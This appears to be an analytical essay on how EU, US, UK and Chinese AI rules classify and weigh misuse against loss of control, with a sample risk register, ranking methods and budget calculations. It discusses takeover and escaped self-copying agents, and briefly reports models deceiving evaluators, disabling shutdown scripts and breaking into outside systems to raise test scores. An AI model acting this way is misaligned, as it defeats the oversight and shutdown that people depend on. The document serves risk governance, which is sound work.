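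The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) applies only to the most capable models. It lists four systemic risks that every signatory with such a model must assess.

| Risk | What it covers | Entries in the sample register |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier to obtain | A: AI-aided pandemic |
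| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | C: escaped AI agents; D: AI takeover |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure | B: AI-aided cyberattack |
| Harmful manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions | None |

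The definition of loss of control doesn't mention damage, so it covers a takeover that kills nobody and destroys nothing. It also covers much milder events, although the AI Act counts a risk as systemic only if its impact is significant and can spread widely. So C and D share a heading despite their very different scale.

The headings don't divide neatly by intent either. The first, which covers biological risk, includes accidents, so a misaligned system that released a pathogen could belong under both that heading and loss of control. The code doesn't specify which heading applies, so a developer needs its own rule to avoid counting the event twice.

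Signatories must also look for risks beyond the four. The code's examples include major accidents and the concentration of power.

### A choice of scales

Measure 3.4 of the code requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each risk. They can express the estimate as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format, using numbers, words or both. The code's examples are a single word such as "moderate" or "critical", a pair such as "unlikely" and "high", and a range of percentages paired with a range of losses in euros.

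A developer could use all three in one report. It might describe the cyberattack in entry B as a 15–25% chance of losing several billion euros, the pandemic in entry A as unlikely with a high impact, and the takeover in entry D as "critical". Each estimate would follow the code, but readers couldn't rank the three without asking what the words meant. Money is also a strange unit for takeover. At the earlier rate of $14 million per death, 8 billion deaths would come to about $112 quadrillion, roughly a thousand times the world's annual economic output.

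It makes sense that the code doesn't require percentages for everything, because a guess about takeover would then look as solid as an estimate based on past cyberattacks. But the code does require methods that are at least "state-of-the-art", so a format that is adequate today may not remain adequate. Murray and colleagues have published a procedure for estimating cyberattack risk numerically, so a developer that still rates this risk "moderate" should have to explain why, even though the code gives that word as an example.

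### Tiers for each risk and a verdict on the whole

Measure 4.1 requires the developer to decide whether the risks are acceptable. For each of the four named risks, the developer must set measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It may also consider the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. For other systemic risks, it can use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable.

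A signatory must therefore define at least one tier for loss of control. This may be why OpenAI lists loss of control in a second document, which it wrote to meet new laws, although its main framework has no threshold for it. A signatory must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far, which gives the regulator some warning.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that under the code developers choose how much risk is acceptable, but must do so in advance (CSET, 2025). That makes it harder for a company to relax its limits just before a release, but it doesn't make the limits consistent across risks, because the code doesn't require tiers for different risks to be equally strict.

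Developers must also judge whether "the overall systemic risk" is acceptable, and justify how their tiers or other criteria ensure that it is. The code contains no rule for adding up the risks, and neither do the Commission's accompanying guidelines, which deal with matters such as which models the rules cover.

One could read the phrase to mean that the total is acceptable whenever every single risk is. But the code names the two judgements side by side each time, and the second would be pointless if it followed automatically from the first. A developer that takes the second judgement seriously has to choose a method, and the choice matters. Suppose that one model is in tier 2 for all four risks, and another is in tier 3 for one risk and tier 1 for the rest. These are the results of three methods:

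| Method | First model (2, 2, 2, 2) | Second model (3, 1, 1, 1) | Riskier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the highest tier | 2 | 3 | Second |
| Add the tier numbers | 8 | 6 | First |
| Count each tier as ten times the harm of the one below, then add | 400 | 1,030 | Second |

The third method is the soundest only if a given tier represents about the same amount of harm in biology, hacking and loss of control, which nothing in the code ensures.

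The code lists features to help developers recognise systemic risks, including how fast a risk can materialise, whether it can set off other risks, and how hard it would be to reverse. It gives these features no weights, but a developer could use them to justify treating one risk more strictly than another. For example, a developer could argue that takeover deserves a stricter limit than a cyberattack because it would be harder to reverse.

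The company makes the final judgement. By the time it puts a model on the market, it normally has to send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which they no longer would be. The code also encourages companies to separate duties. In the arrangement it suggests, a board committee oversees the risks, and the executive who monitors them doesn't also run research or product development.

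The public may see only a summary of the report, and CSET criticises the code for requiring companies to publish one only in limited circumstances. Outsiders therefore can't easily find out how companies weigh misuse against loss of control. The AI Office receives reports from several companies and can compare them. It also chairs a taskforce that the signatories created to help apply the code consistently, and that taskforce would be a sensible place to agree on a method for weighing the two risks.

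### Whether a shorter deadline means a worse incident

The EU requires a company to send its first report of a serious incident within a set number of days after it learns that its model was involved. These deadlines seem at first to rank harms implicitly.

| Deadline | What the model led to |
|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 5 days | A serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model or a model copying itself out of secure storage |
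| 10 days | A person's death |
| 15 days | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights |

The code's reporting deadlines do not consistently follow severity, although the Future of Life Institute describes the reports as due "according to severity". A company must report the theft of a model sooner than a death, and the pandemic in entry A could have a later deadline than a break-in that hurt nobody. The code links severity to the detail in a report and the resources a company devotes to it, but does not explain the order of the deadlines.

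Urgency explains the order of the deadlines better. Other operators may need a warning within days if an attack is spreading from one power company to the next, or if a thief can make more copies of a model. The order also comes partly from the AI Act, which already sets limits of 2, 10 and 15 days for incidents involving high-risk AI systems, although the five-day class is new.

That class treats misuse and loss of control alike. If a model leaves secure storage, the deadline is the same whether a thief took it or it copied itself. This makes sense because the company may not know at first which happened. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would also fall into this class, even though nobody died.

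A takeover without a break-in, disruption or injury would have no obvious reporting deadline. People might gradually hand over decisions until they could no longer take them back, without any event that a company had to report. The deadlines also start late for some harms. Investigators might need months to discover that a model had helped to start a pandemic, so the AI Office could hear about the worst misuse event in the sample register last.

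### One threshold in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to a very harmful incident. The incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. It must also involve a model doing at least one of the following:

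- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The first item in California's definition is misuse and the third is loss of control. The second can be either, because a criminal might launch an agent and leave it to work alone, or the agent might start attacking without anyone's instructions. New York's RAISE Act originally set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and had no separate item for evading control. Amendments in 2026 aligned its definition with California's, and the law takes effect in January 2027.

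The pandemic in entry A clearly exceeds the threshold, and so does takeover if it kills everyone. The two smaller entries are less certain. The cyberattack in entry B does more than enough damage, but it may fall outside the definition if criminals direct the model at every step, because the definition requires the model to act without meaningful oversight. This is an odd result for a law about misuse, since closer supervision by the criminals would make their attack less likely to be covered.

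The escaped agents in entry C cause 50 deaths, one too few to meet the law's threshold of more than 50, although serious injuries could make up the difference. Their $2 billion in losses would be enough only if the losses were damage to property from a single incident. Business that hospitals and banks lose during a disruption may not count as property, and a court might treat a little damage in each of a hundred places as a hundred incidents.

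The definition leaves out a loss of control that does no countable damage, such as a peaceful takeover that left everyone alive and their property intact, even if people never governed themselves again. It could still cover agents that copied themselves to thousands of rented machines and then waited, because the law includes foreseeable risks as well as past harm. The EU's definition doesn't depend on damage, so it would also cover the peaceful takeover.

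California's incident-reporting rules are wider. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The deception need not cause any damage. Developers must also report any loss of control that causes death or bodily injury.

Misuse generally has to reach the catastrophic threshold before developers must report it. Suppose a terrorist uses a model's advice to make a chemical weapon and kills ten people, while a runaway agent injures one person. The developer would have to report the injury but probably not the chemical attack. This is reasonable for a warning system, though it would be indefensible as a ranking of harm. Small failures of control may be the only evidence anyone gets before a large one, whereas police would investigate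 a chemical attack anyway.

The law also treats the baseline without AI differently for the two kinds of risk. It excludes information from a model if people can find something substantially similar elsewhere, unless the other source is also an AI model. A developer therefore can't excuse dangerous advice because a competitor's chatbot gives it too, which is stricter than Google DeepMind's approach to misuse. Loss of control needs no such exclusion because the harm comes from the model's own actions rather than from information it provides.

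The threshold in California's law determines only which risks a developer has to address. The law does not rank the risks above it, even if one would kill 60 people and another would kill everyone alive. It requires a risk to be "foreseeable and material" but sets no numerical probability. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, and California can fine them up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow their own framework. Developers still decide how to divide their efforts among the risks.

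### Proposals in Congress

The United States had no comparable federal law in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer newsletter, December 2026) describes three major proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

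The proposals group harms mainly through these powers over models. The MONITOR Act, for example, would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Approval covers the whole model, so an official, like a developer under the EU code, would have to give one answer for a model that might be very safe against misuse by terrorists but rather likely to evade its monitors.

The SAFE AI Act separates the two kinds of harm in one respect, because it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This would put a price on events like the escape in entry C without requiring anyone to rank them. Liability would do less about takeover, because nobody could collect damages if it led to human extinction.

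### Britain's three documents

The UK government deals with AI risk in three documents with different purposes. The *National Risk Register 2026* scores acute events, such as floods, pandemics and cyberattacks, by likelihood and impact. It is meant for people who prepare for emergencies, including those in businesses and charities.

The second document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, covers challenges that develop over the medium to long term, including AI. It uses a different method and doesn't rate AI on the register's five-point scales. The third is the science department's AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios.

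Jarvis confirmed this in February 2026, when an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would also include such scenarios. He did not commit either way, but said the government keeps the register under review so that its scenarios are the most appropriate ones for emergency preparedness. Earlier editions explain more fully that chronic risks are kept separate because they do their damage gradually and call for changes in policy more than for an emergency response.

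This is a sensible way to assign work. A hospital manager who plans for a surge of patients needs a scenario with a number of casualties, and a gradual change in who makes decisions doesn't provide one. But the arrangement makes it impossible to compare all the entries in the sample register from published documents:

| Entry | Where it fits | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| A: AI-aided pandemic | *National Risk Register* | A score for pandemics, but not how much AI adds to it |
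| B: AI-aided cyberattack | *National Risk Register* | Scores for several kinds of cyberattack, with or without AI |
| C: escaped AI agents | Science department's register | That loss-of-control scenarios are on the list |
| D: AI takeover | Science department's register, if it counts as one of those scenarios | The same |

A reader can therefore compare a cyberattack with a flood, but not with an escape by AI agents. Ministers may see a fuller comparison in private. Members of Parliament have to rely on ministers' answers if they want to know whether the government spends too little on one of these risks.

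Loss of control also fits poorly among the chronic risks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took only about a day to break in, and the Cabinet Office's work on responding to such incidents suggests that part of the government already treats them as possible emergencies.

One remedy would be to split the risk by speed. Officials could add a scenario like entry C to the National Risk Register and leave the gradual surrender of decisions in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. They could then compare the escaped agents with the cyberattack in entry B, if they judged both over the same number of years. Takeover might still be left out because officials might not consider it plausible enough, so an organisation that copied the British arrangement would need to decide who was responsible for that risk.

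### A Chinese list with loss of control in several places

China's main AI safety framework comes from TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee that worked under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the second version, from September 2025, added risks including the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A year later, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) covered AI agents much more extensively.

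The framework sorts risks by where they arise. Inherent risks come from faults in models, data and computing equipment. Application risks come from the way people use AI, and derivative risks come from its wider effects on society. Loss of control appears under all three headings:

- Among the inherent risks, a model may take permissions that nobody gave it, deceive its evaluators or refuse instructions. The framework mentions reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, and of models that broke into real outside systems to improve a test score.
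- Among the application risks, an agent with a legitimate task may break the rules and launch a cyberattack by itself.
- The derivative risks include the possibility that AI escapes human control altogether.

This arrangement follows a failure from its cause to its most serious result, which could help an engineer decide where to intervene. It is less useful for estimating the total risk from loss of control, because a single chain of events could appear in three places.

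Cyberattacks are easier to compare. The framework has one heading for both people who use AI to attack networks and AI agents that attack without instructions. A bank's security staff need much the same defences against both, so it makes sense to keep them together. The sample register instead separates entries B and C by intent, so it needs a tag to show that both may involve hacking.

TC260 recommends grading an AI system's risks by the setting in which people use it, how intelligent it is, and how widely people use it, then matching safeguards to the grade. The 2025 version of the framework had five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

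These criteria measure exposure more than harm, and they suit a product such as a medical chatbot better than an unreleased model. A popular chatbot that gives slightly wrong advice would rate high for scale of use, while the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face would have rated low because its only users were inside OpenAI. An assessor would have to let the intelligence criterion override the scale criterion to grade the prototype high enough.

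The legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the framework is guidance, not binding law, although regulators can use it as a benchmark when they supervise companies. A company that follows it may earn more trust from its users. The framework therefore somewhat influences how Chinese companies describe misuse and loss of control, but it doesn't require them to choose between the two.

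### Sorting by the response a risk needs

A World Internet Conference report sorts situations by urgency and potential consequences instead of ranking them by type of harm. Urgency depends on how much harm is already happening, how fast it can spread and how long people have to intervene. Consequences depend on how far the harm could reach, how long it could last and whether anyone could reverse it. The report draws on experts from China and elsewhere and doesn't represent any government.

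| | More limited consequences | Widespread consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **More urgent** | Respond quickly and contain the harm | Test for dangerous abilities before release and keep the means to intervene |
| **Less urgent** | Manage routinely and review from time to time | Monitor over the long term and adjust early |

Misuse and loss of control can share a cell in this grid. A pandemic caused by misuse and an AI takeover would probably both need safeguards before release, because it might be too late to prevent most of the harm once either began. A run of ordinary ransomware attacks and a group of AI agents that engineers could delete in an afternoon would both need a quick response. If the agents had spread to machines that nobody could find, they would move to the cell for urgent and widespread harm.

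The grid is useful for choosing a type of response, and it avoids the false precision of multiplied scores. But it doesn't record likelihood separately, so a takeover with a 0.1% chance and one with a 10% chance could end up in the same cell. The conference set no numerical limits for either dimension. An organisation that could fund only one more project would still have to choose between a better test for biological knowledge and a better way to shut down agents.

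Many governments also lack the information they need to judge urgency. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries the conference examined had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Without such reports, officials may give a risk low priority only because nobody has told them about it.

### Who compares what

The table below sets out what each arrangement compares and who makes the final judgement.

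| Arrangement | What it compares | Scale | Who makes the final judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Each systemic risk, and the overall risk, with what the developer considers acceptable | The developer's own tiers, with estimates in numbers or words | The developer, with enforcement by the Commission |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Possible incidents with a single damage threshold | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | The developer, which the state can fine for violations |
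| US federal proposals | Advanced models with the government's idea of a dangerous one | No scale in force | A new federal regulator, if Congress passes one of them |
| UK *National Risk Register* | Acute events with one another | Likelihood and impact, each from 1 to 5 | Government officials |
| UK *Chronic Risks Analysis* | Long-term challenges, including AI | A separate method without the register's scores | Government officials |
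| UK science department's AI risk register | AI risks, including loss of control | No published scores | The science department |
| China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* | AI risks in different settings | Grades that depend on setting, intelligence and scale of use | Companies that apply the guidance, and regulators that use it as a yardstick |

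## Testing which method distorts priorities least

No developer or government can show that its method for comparing misuse with loss of control ranks the risks correctly, because there is no record of AI takeovers to check the ranking against. An organisation can still test how its ranking changes when it alters a scale, a category or a single estimate.

### Six tests

Six questions expose most of the distortions:

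1. Does the order survive a small shift in the limits between bands?
2. Does one number that nobody can measure decide everything?
3. Can the method tell a million deaths from extinction?
4. Does it register harm without deaths?
5. Can an entry's owner change its rank by splitting or merging entries?
6. Does it guide the next decision?

The questions about bands and splitting come from research on rank reversal. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025), a paper on a common way of weighing options by several criteria, gives examples of changes that shouldn't affect a ranking but sometimes do, such as adding a near-duplicate of an option or switching to a new scale.

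Both changes affect the multi-attribute score. In the sample register, the pandemic (A) has a multiplied score of 15, just behind the cyberattack (B) and the escaped agents (C), which each score 16. If likelihood level 4 started at 2% instead of 5%, A would score 20 and come first. If a biosecurity team split A into three equally likely pathways, each would have a chance of about 0.67% and score 10. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* points out that people often set the limits between low, medium and high ratings arbitrarily, mainly for simplicity.

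Even the direction of the numbering can change the ranking. A review of 30 papers that recommend risk matrices, summarised by the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE), found that people number their scales in both directions. Suppose the sample register used 1 for the worst level and 5 for the mildest, so that the lowest score marked the greatest risk. A would score 3 × 1 = 3, B and C would each score 2 × 2 = 4, and takeover (D) would score 5 × 1 = 5. A would move from third place to first.

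Ranking by expected deaths uses no bands, so splitting a risk can't move it into a lower one, but it can still change the order. If an analyst divided takeover into 250 equally likely pathways, each would have 32,000 expected deaths and rank below the pandemic, which has 40,000, although takeover's total would stay at 8 million.

The table applies the six tests to the simplest version of each method: a count of deaths alone, a multiplied score, strict lexical priority, and capability thresholds with no overall total.

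| | Expected deaths | Multi-attribute score | Lexical priority | Separate tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order in the sample register | D, A, B, C | B and C tied, then A, D | D, then A, B, C | None |
| Survives a shift in bands? | Yes, it has none | No, A can move from third to first | Yes, unless bands define ties | No order to change, but a new threshold changes who must act |
| Free of one decisive, unmeasurable number? | No, D supplies 99.5% of the total | Yes, D stays last even if its chance doubles | No, the chance of an existential outcome decides | Mostly |
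| Tells a million deaths from extinction? | Yes | No, both get the top score | Yes | Rarely |
| Registers harm without deaths? | No | Yes, if the scale lists it | Yes, if it is permanent and drastic | Yes, if a threshold describes it |
| Resists splitting? | The total does, but ranks don't | No | Yes, unless there is a cut-off | No, each new track can add its own allowance |
| Guides the next decision? | Yes, once someone estimates what each action changes | Poorly | Yes, but nearly everything goes to the first tier | Yes for one model's safeguards, no for a shared budget |
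| Worst failure | A takeover that kills nobody scores zero | Takeover comes last | A one-in-a-trillion cut in takeover risk can outweigh a pandemic | Nobody sees the total risk |
| Still the best choice for | Dividing money among deadly risks | Sorting risks for emergency planning | Setting a limit on existential risk | Choosing safeguards for a particular model |

The multi-attribute score avoids depending on one unmeasurable number only because evidence about takeover hardly changes the score, so passing this test doesn't count in its favor.

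Using expected deaths distorts priorities least when an organisation divides its budget. The method's failures are easy to see, and an assessor can fix most of them by counting disempowerment as an equivalent number of deaths and showing the range behind each estimate. The failures of a multi-attribute score are in its scoring bands, which a board is unlikely to examine. Lexical priority and separate tracks work better as limits on what an organisation may do than as ways to divide its budget.

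### Paying for reductions in risk

Money should go to the action that removes the most risk for its cost, which isn't always an action against the largest risk.

Suppose two actions cost $10 million each. One is a programme that screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences. It cuts the likelihood of A by a tenth, which averts 40,000 × 0.1 = 4,000 expected deaths. The other is an alignment project, which researches how to make AI systems do what people intend. It cuts the likelihood of D by a thousandth, which averts 8,000,000 × 0.001 = 8,000 expected deaths. The alignment project averts more expected deaths for the same money as long as it cuts the likelihood of D by more than 0.05% of its current value.

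This result is much more fragile than the ranking of the two risks. D outranks A if its chance is above 5 in a million, a 200th of the register's figure. But if the project cuts D's chance by a thousandth, it beats the screening programme only when that chance is above 0.05%, half the register's figure. An organisation that relied on the 200-fold gap between the risks would be far too confident that the project is the better choice.

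A sceptic can also object that the thousandth is a guess. A biosecurity team can send test orders to DNA suppliers and count how many the screening stops. That count is a measurement, though it doesn't show how many attackers would find another route. Alignment researchers have no equivalent. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard, meaning the chance of catastrophe per month.

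The available figures come from models that rest on judgement. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that spends 50% of its computing power on more capable AI, 5% on safety research and 45% on customers during 18 months of very rapid progress. The company then moves part of the customers' share to safety research, mostly early on, and customers receive 11.5% less service over the period than they otherwise would have. In the model, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with a lower starting risk.

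Those are relative cuts of about 32% and 44%, hundreds of times the 0.05% needed to break even. However, the effort in the model is far larger than a $10 million project, and the productivity assumed for that effort comes from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The model makes a useful cut in takeover risk look possible, but it doesn't show that a particular project would achieve one.

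The estimate of a project's effect should account for doubt about whether the project will work. A project with a 1-in-20 chance of cutting D by 1%, and otherwise no effect, cuts it by 0.05% on average, which is the break-even point. If the project also has a 1-in-20 chance of raising D by 1%, perhaps because its findings help companies build more capable systems, its average effect is zero.

Choosing actions one at a time from the top of a list can also waste money. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, explains that such lists don't give the greatest risk reduction for the money when the effects of different actions are uncertain and correlated. Suppose three projects cost the same and could each block the same route to takeover. One success averts 10,000 expected deaths, and further successes add nothing. Two of the projects depend on reading a model's reasoning,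 so they succeed or fail together, with a 50% chance of success. The third isolates the model's computers and has an independent 40% chance of success.

An organisation that can afford two projects and follows the list will fund the two that each have a 50% chance of working, averting 5,000 deaths on average. If it funds one of them and the isolation project, the chance that at least one works is 70%, and it averts 7,000 deaths on average. Cox therefore recommends choosing a portfolio of actions instead of working down a list.

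One catastrophe can also change the value of preventing another. According to an American Economic Association summary of research by the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, each potential catastrophe is a background risk for decisions about the others. If takeover had a 50% chance of killing everyone soon after the pandemic, each person saved from the pandemic would still have a 50% chance of dying soon in the takeover. At the register's 0.1%, an assessor can ignore this effect.

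### Choosing without trusted probabilities

Some people will reject every probability in these calculations. Researchers call a situation deeply uncertain when decision-makers don't know the probabilities or can't agree on them. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that plans based on a forecast tend to fail in these situations, either because people get stuck arguing about the assumptions or because they adopt a plan that works only if the forecast is right.

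In robust decision-making, analysts start with a set of plans, test each one in hundreds of possible futures, look for the conditions under which it fails, and revise it. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) recommends using several models and involving decision-makers and the public in the analysis. One common measure is regret, the gap between a plan's result and the best result available in the same future.

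The calculation for the sample register is short because it covers only two futures. The organisation has $20 million to divide between screening and alignment, and doubling the spending on either doubles its effect. The middle columns give expected deaths averted.

| Plan | If alignment work has no effect | If it works as estimated | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on screening | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
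| Half on each | 4,000 | 12,000 | 4,000 |
| All on alignment | 0 | 16,000 | 8,000 |

The even split has the smallest worst-case regret, and finding it doesn't require estimating how likely either future is. But an analyst might add a future in which takeover has a 1% chance and alignment work succeeds, so that each $10 million averts 80,000 expected deaths. The plan with the smallest worst-case regret would then put $19 million into alignment. Analysts would therefore be arguing about which futures are plausible enough to include, instead of about D's probability.

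Gan's model of computing power gives some support for committing to a plan early. Gan used the same regret rule to choose a fixed allocation before the modelled regulator knew how safety research would work. In the cases tested, this allocation did only slightly worse than one chosen with that knowledge, unless safety research also made AI more capable.

Robust plans often include changes agreed in advance. The organisation might begin with the even split and move $5 million to alignment if AI agents anywhere stay outside human control for a day. Mengesha finds that AI companies' triggers miss events that cross categories, such as a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems. They also miss ambiguous events, such as a model that copies itself outside the company but fails to improve itself.

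Mengesha proposes a registry of responses to fill these gaps. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state in advance what they would do in each scenario, and a public authority would check their plans for gaps and conflicts. An organisation could start by adding a trigger and a response to each entry in its own register.

Alternatively, an organisation can pay to learn more before it commits. The value of information is how much an answer would improve the decision. If the two futures in the table are equally likely, every plan averts 8,000 expected deaths on average. An organisation that knew which future was coming would put all its money into the better action and avert 12,000 on average. An organisation without that knowledge could therefore spend up to a third of its budget on a study that identified the future with certainty, and do no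 worse than if it had skipped the study.

*Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) applies similar reasoning to global catastrophic risks (GCRs) such as nuclear war and asteroid impacts. It measures risk reduction per unit of cost, which avoids putting a price on civilisation. Since no real study removes all doubt, the value of perfect information is an upper limit on research spending.

The calculation also helps an organisation choose what to study. In *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025) use the value of information to rank uncertain inputs by how much it is worth to settle each one. In the choice between two $10 million actions, learning that the pandemic would kill 3 million people instead of 2 million would not change the decision, because screening would still avert fewer expected deaths (6,000) than alignment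 (8,000). Learning that the chance of takeover was below 0.05% would reverse it.

Research can't settle a moral disagreement, such as whether people who don't yet exist should count, but an organisation can divide its budget among the different views in proportion to its confidence in each. Suppose an organisation with $20 million has 40% confidence that existential outcomes should come first, 40% that it should pay only for effects it can measure, and 20% that it should concentrate on harms with precedents. It would then spend $8 million on alignment, $8 million on screening, and $4 million on defences against cyberattacks and escaped agents.

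No single estimate then determines how the whole budget is spent, but some of the money does little good by the standards of the other views. B and C together have only 105 expected deaths, so the last $4 million looks nearly wasted to anyone who counts deaths. The shares can also be manipulated in the same way as register entries, since someone who describes one view as two slightly different ones may double its share.

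Studies are worth funding when people disagree about facts and have time to wait. Robust decision-making helps when they have to act before the results are in. Dividing the budget is best kept for moral disagreements that no evidence would resolve.

### A combined procedure

The following procedure uses each method for the job it does best. It is one defensible design among several.

1. Staff write every entry with the same time window, baseline and assumptions about safeguards. They fix the families of scenarios before anyone estimates a probability, and assess misuse and loss of control in parallel, as Carpenter and colleagues recommend for different categories of risk.
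2. The organisation sets a risk ceiling for existential outcomes and adds up their probability across all entries, including any chance that a pandemic ends humanity. A developer above the ceiling postpones whatever creates the excess, such as a more capable model. An organisation that doesn't create the risk reports the problem to a body that can act, then continues.
3. Assessors record deaths as a range with a mean. They list economic loss, disempowerment and other non-fatal harm separately, without converting it.
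4. Staff list possible actions and estimate how much each reduces risk per $1 million, counting its effect on every entry. They then choose the best combination.
5. An analyst repeats the calculation with each doubtful number at both ends of its range, with several death equivalents for disempowerment, and with entries split or merged. If an action's place changes, the analyst reports why.
6. Managers may override the result, but they write down the reason, the name of the person responsible and the evidence that would change their minds.

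In the sample register, the ceiling has the largest effect. The chance of takeover is twice the ceiling of 0.05% over five years. The $10 million alignment project lowers that chance by only 0.0001 percentage points, so the organisation would need about 500 equally effective projects, costing $5 billion, to reach the ceiling. A developer probably couldn't meet the ceiling by funding more projects and would have to change what it builds, or when.

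The ceiling also limits a trade that expected deaths would allow. Ziosi and colleagues describe a risk management principle called "globally at least equivalent", which lets an organisation accept one risk if it achieves an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. A company that eliminated the pandemic risk in entry A could use this principle to justify raising the chance of takeover by 5 in a million. The procedure would allow that trade only if the total stayed below the ceiling.

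For the separate record of other harms, an organisation could borrow from RAND's homeland security work, which described risks in six categories: deaths and injuries, economic damage, environmental damage, disruption of critical infrastructure, wellbeing, and essential national functions. RAND chose its measures to describe risks fully without counting the same effect twice. A register of AI risks would need to add permanent loss of self-government, because a peaceful takeover might otherwise appear only as a disruption to government.

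Numerical estimates also let assessors distinguish a safeguard that makes harm less likely from one that makes it less severe, as Caputo and colleagues note. For example, screening DNA orders makes a pandemic less likely, while stocking vaccines reduces the number of deaths.

Overrides are useful because calculations miss things. With only 5 expected deaths, C would attract almost no money. A manager might fund work on shutting down escaped agents anyway, because a company that can't delete a few agents is unlikely to stop a takeover. That is a good reason, but it concerns D, so the assessor should respond to the written override by counting the project's effect on D as well.

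The procedure's main weakness is that nobody knows where to set the ceiling. Gan cites an example from the AI Futures Project that would cap existential risk at 1% per company per month. At a constant 1% a month, the risk over five years would be about 45%, while D's 0.1% over the same period is less than 0.002% a month. The developer in the sample register could continue under the monthly cap but would have to stop under the 0.05% ceiling. The proposal is meant for a period of much faster and more dangerous progress than the register assumes, but the gap is still enormous.

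A company may also be unable to keep its promise. In Gan's scenario, with a ceiling close to the 1% cap, the final model without protection would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. This takes at least 17 months at the assumed productivity, even if the company uses all its computing power for safety. Gan allows 30 months for the whole period, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the company. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, the company can't meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

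The remaining steps depend on people who have reasons to exaggerate. A team that wants funding will be optimistic about its own project, so someone outside the team should estimate the project's effect. Because non-fatal harm is recorded separately, managers must also weigh deaths against lost freedom without a formula. If they override most results, the procedure has little influence on priorities.

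No one has shown that a design like this works for the most capable AI systems, either. Ziosi and colleagues call the suitability of robust decision-making, cost–benefit analysis and multi-criteria methods in this field "largely untested". An organisation could try the procedure alongside its existing one for a year and examine each decision where the two differ.

### Questions for an auditor

Auditors need more than the latest version of a register. According to Ziosi and colleagues, it should also document its scope and assumptions, how staff identified the risks, and what changed between versions. An auditor with that record can ask these questions:

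| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Which entries changed rank, and what new evidence explains each change? | Staff changed the bands or weights, but there is no new evidence |
| Do all entries use the same period, baseline and safeguards? | Misuse covers two years with safeguards, and loss of control covers five years without them |
| Has anyone split or merged entries since the last version? | A risk fell below a cut-off while its total probability stayed the same |
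| Where does a takeover that kills nobody appear? | It scores zero, or no one is responsible for it |
| What is the combined chance of an existential outcome? | Every team meets its own limit, but nobody has added up the total |
| Which single estimate would change the spending plan if it were ten times higher or lower? | Nobody has checked |
| What reduction in risk did the last $1 million buy? | The budget repeats last year's split |
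| Who estimated each risk and the effect of each project? | The team that wants the money or the product launch supplied the figures |
| Whom do the overrides favour? | Nearly all of them permit an earlier release |

A board that reads the audit should also find out who controlled it. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid a supposedly external assessor, set the scope, and in some cases could block publication of bad results. Under those terms, the developer could exclude the most awkward questions before the audit began.
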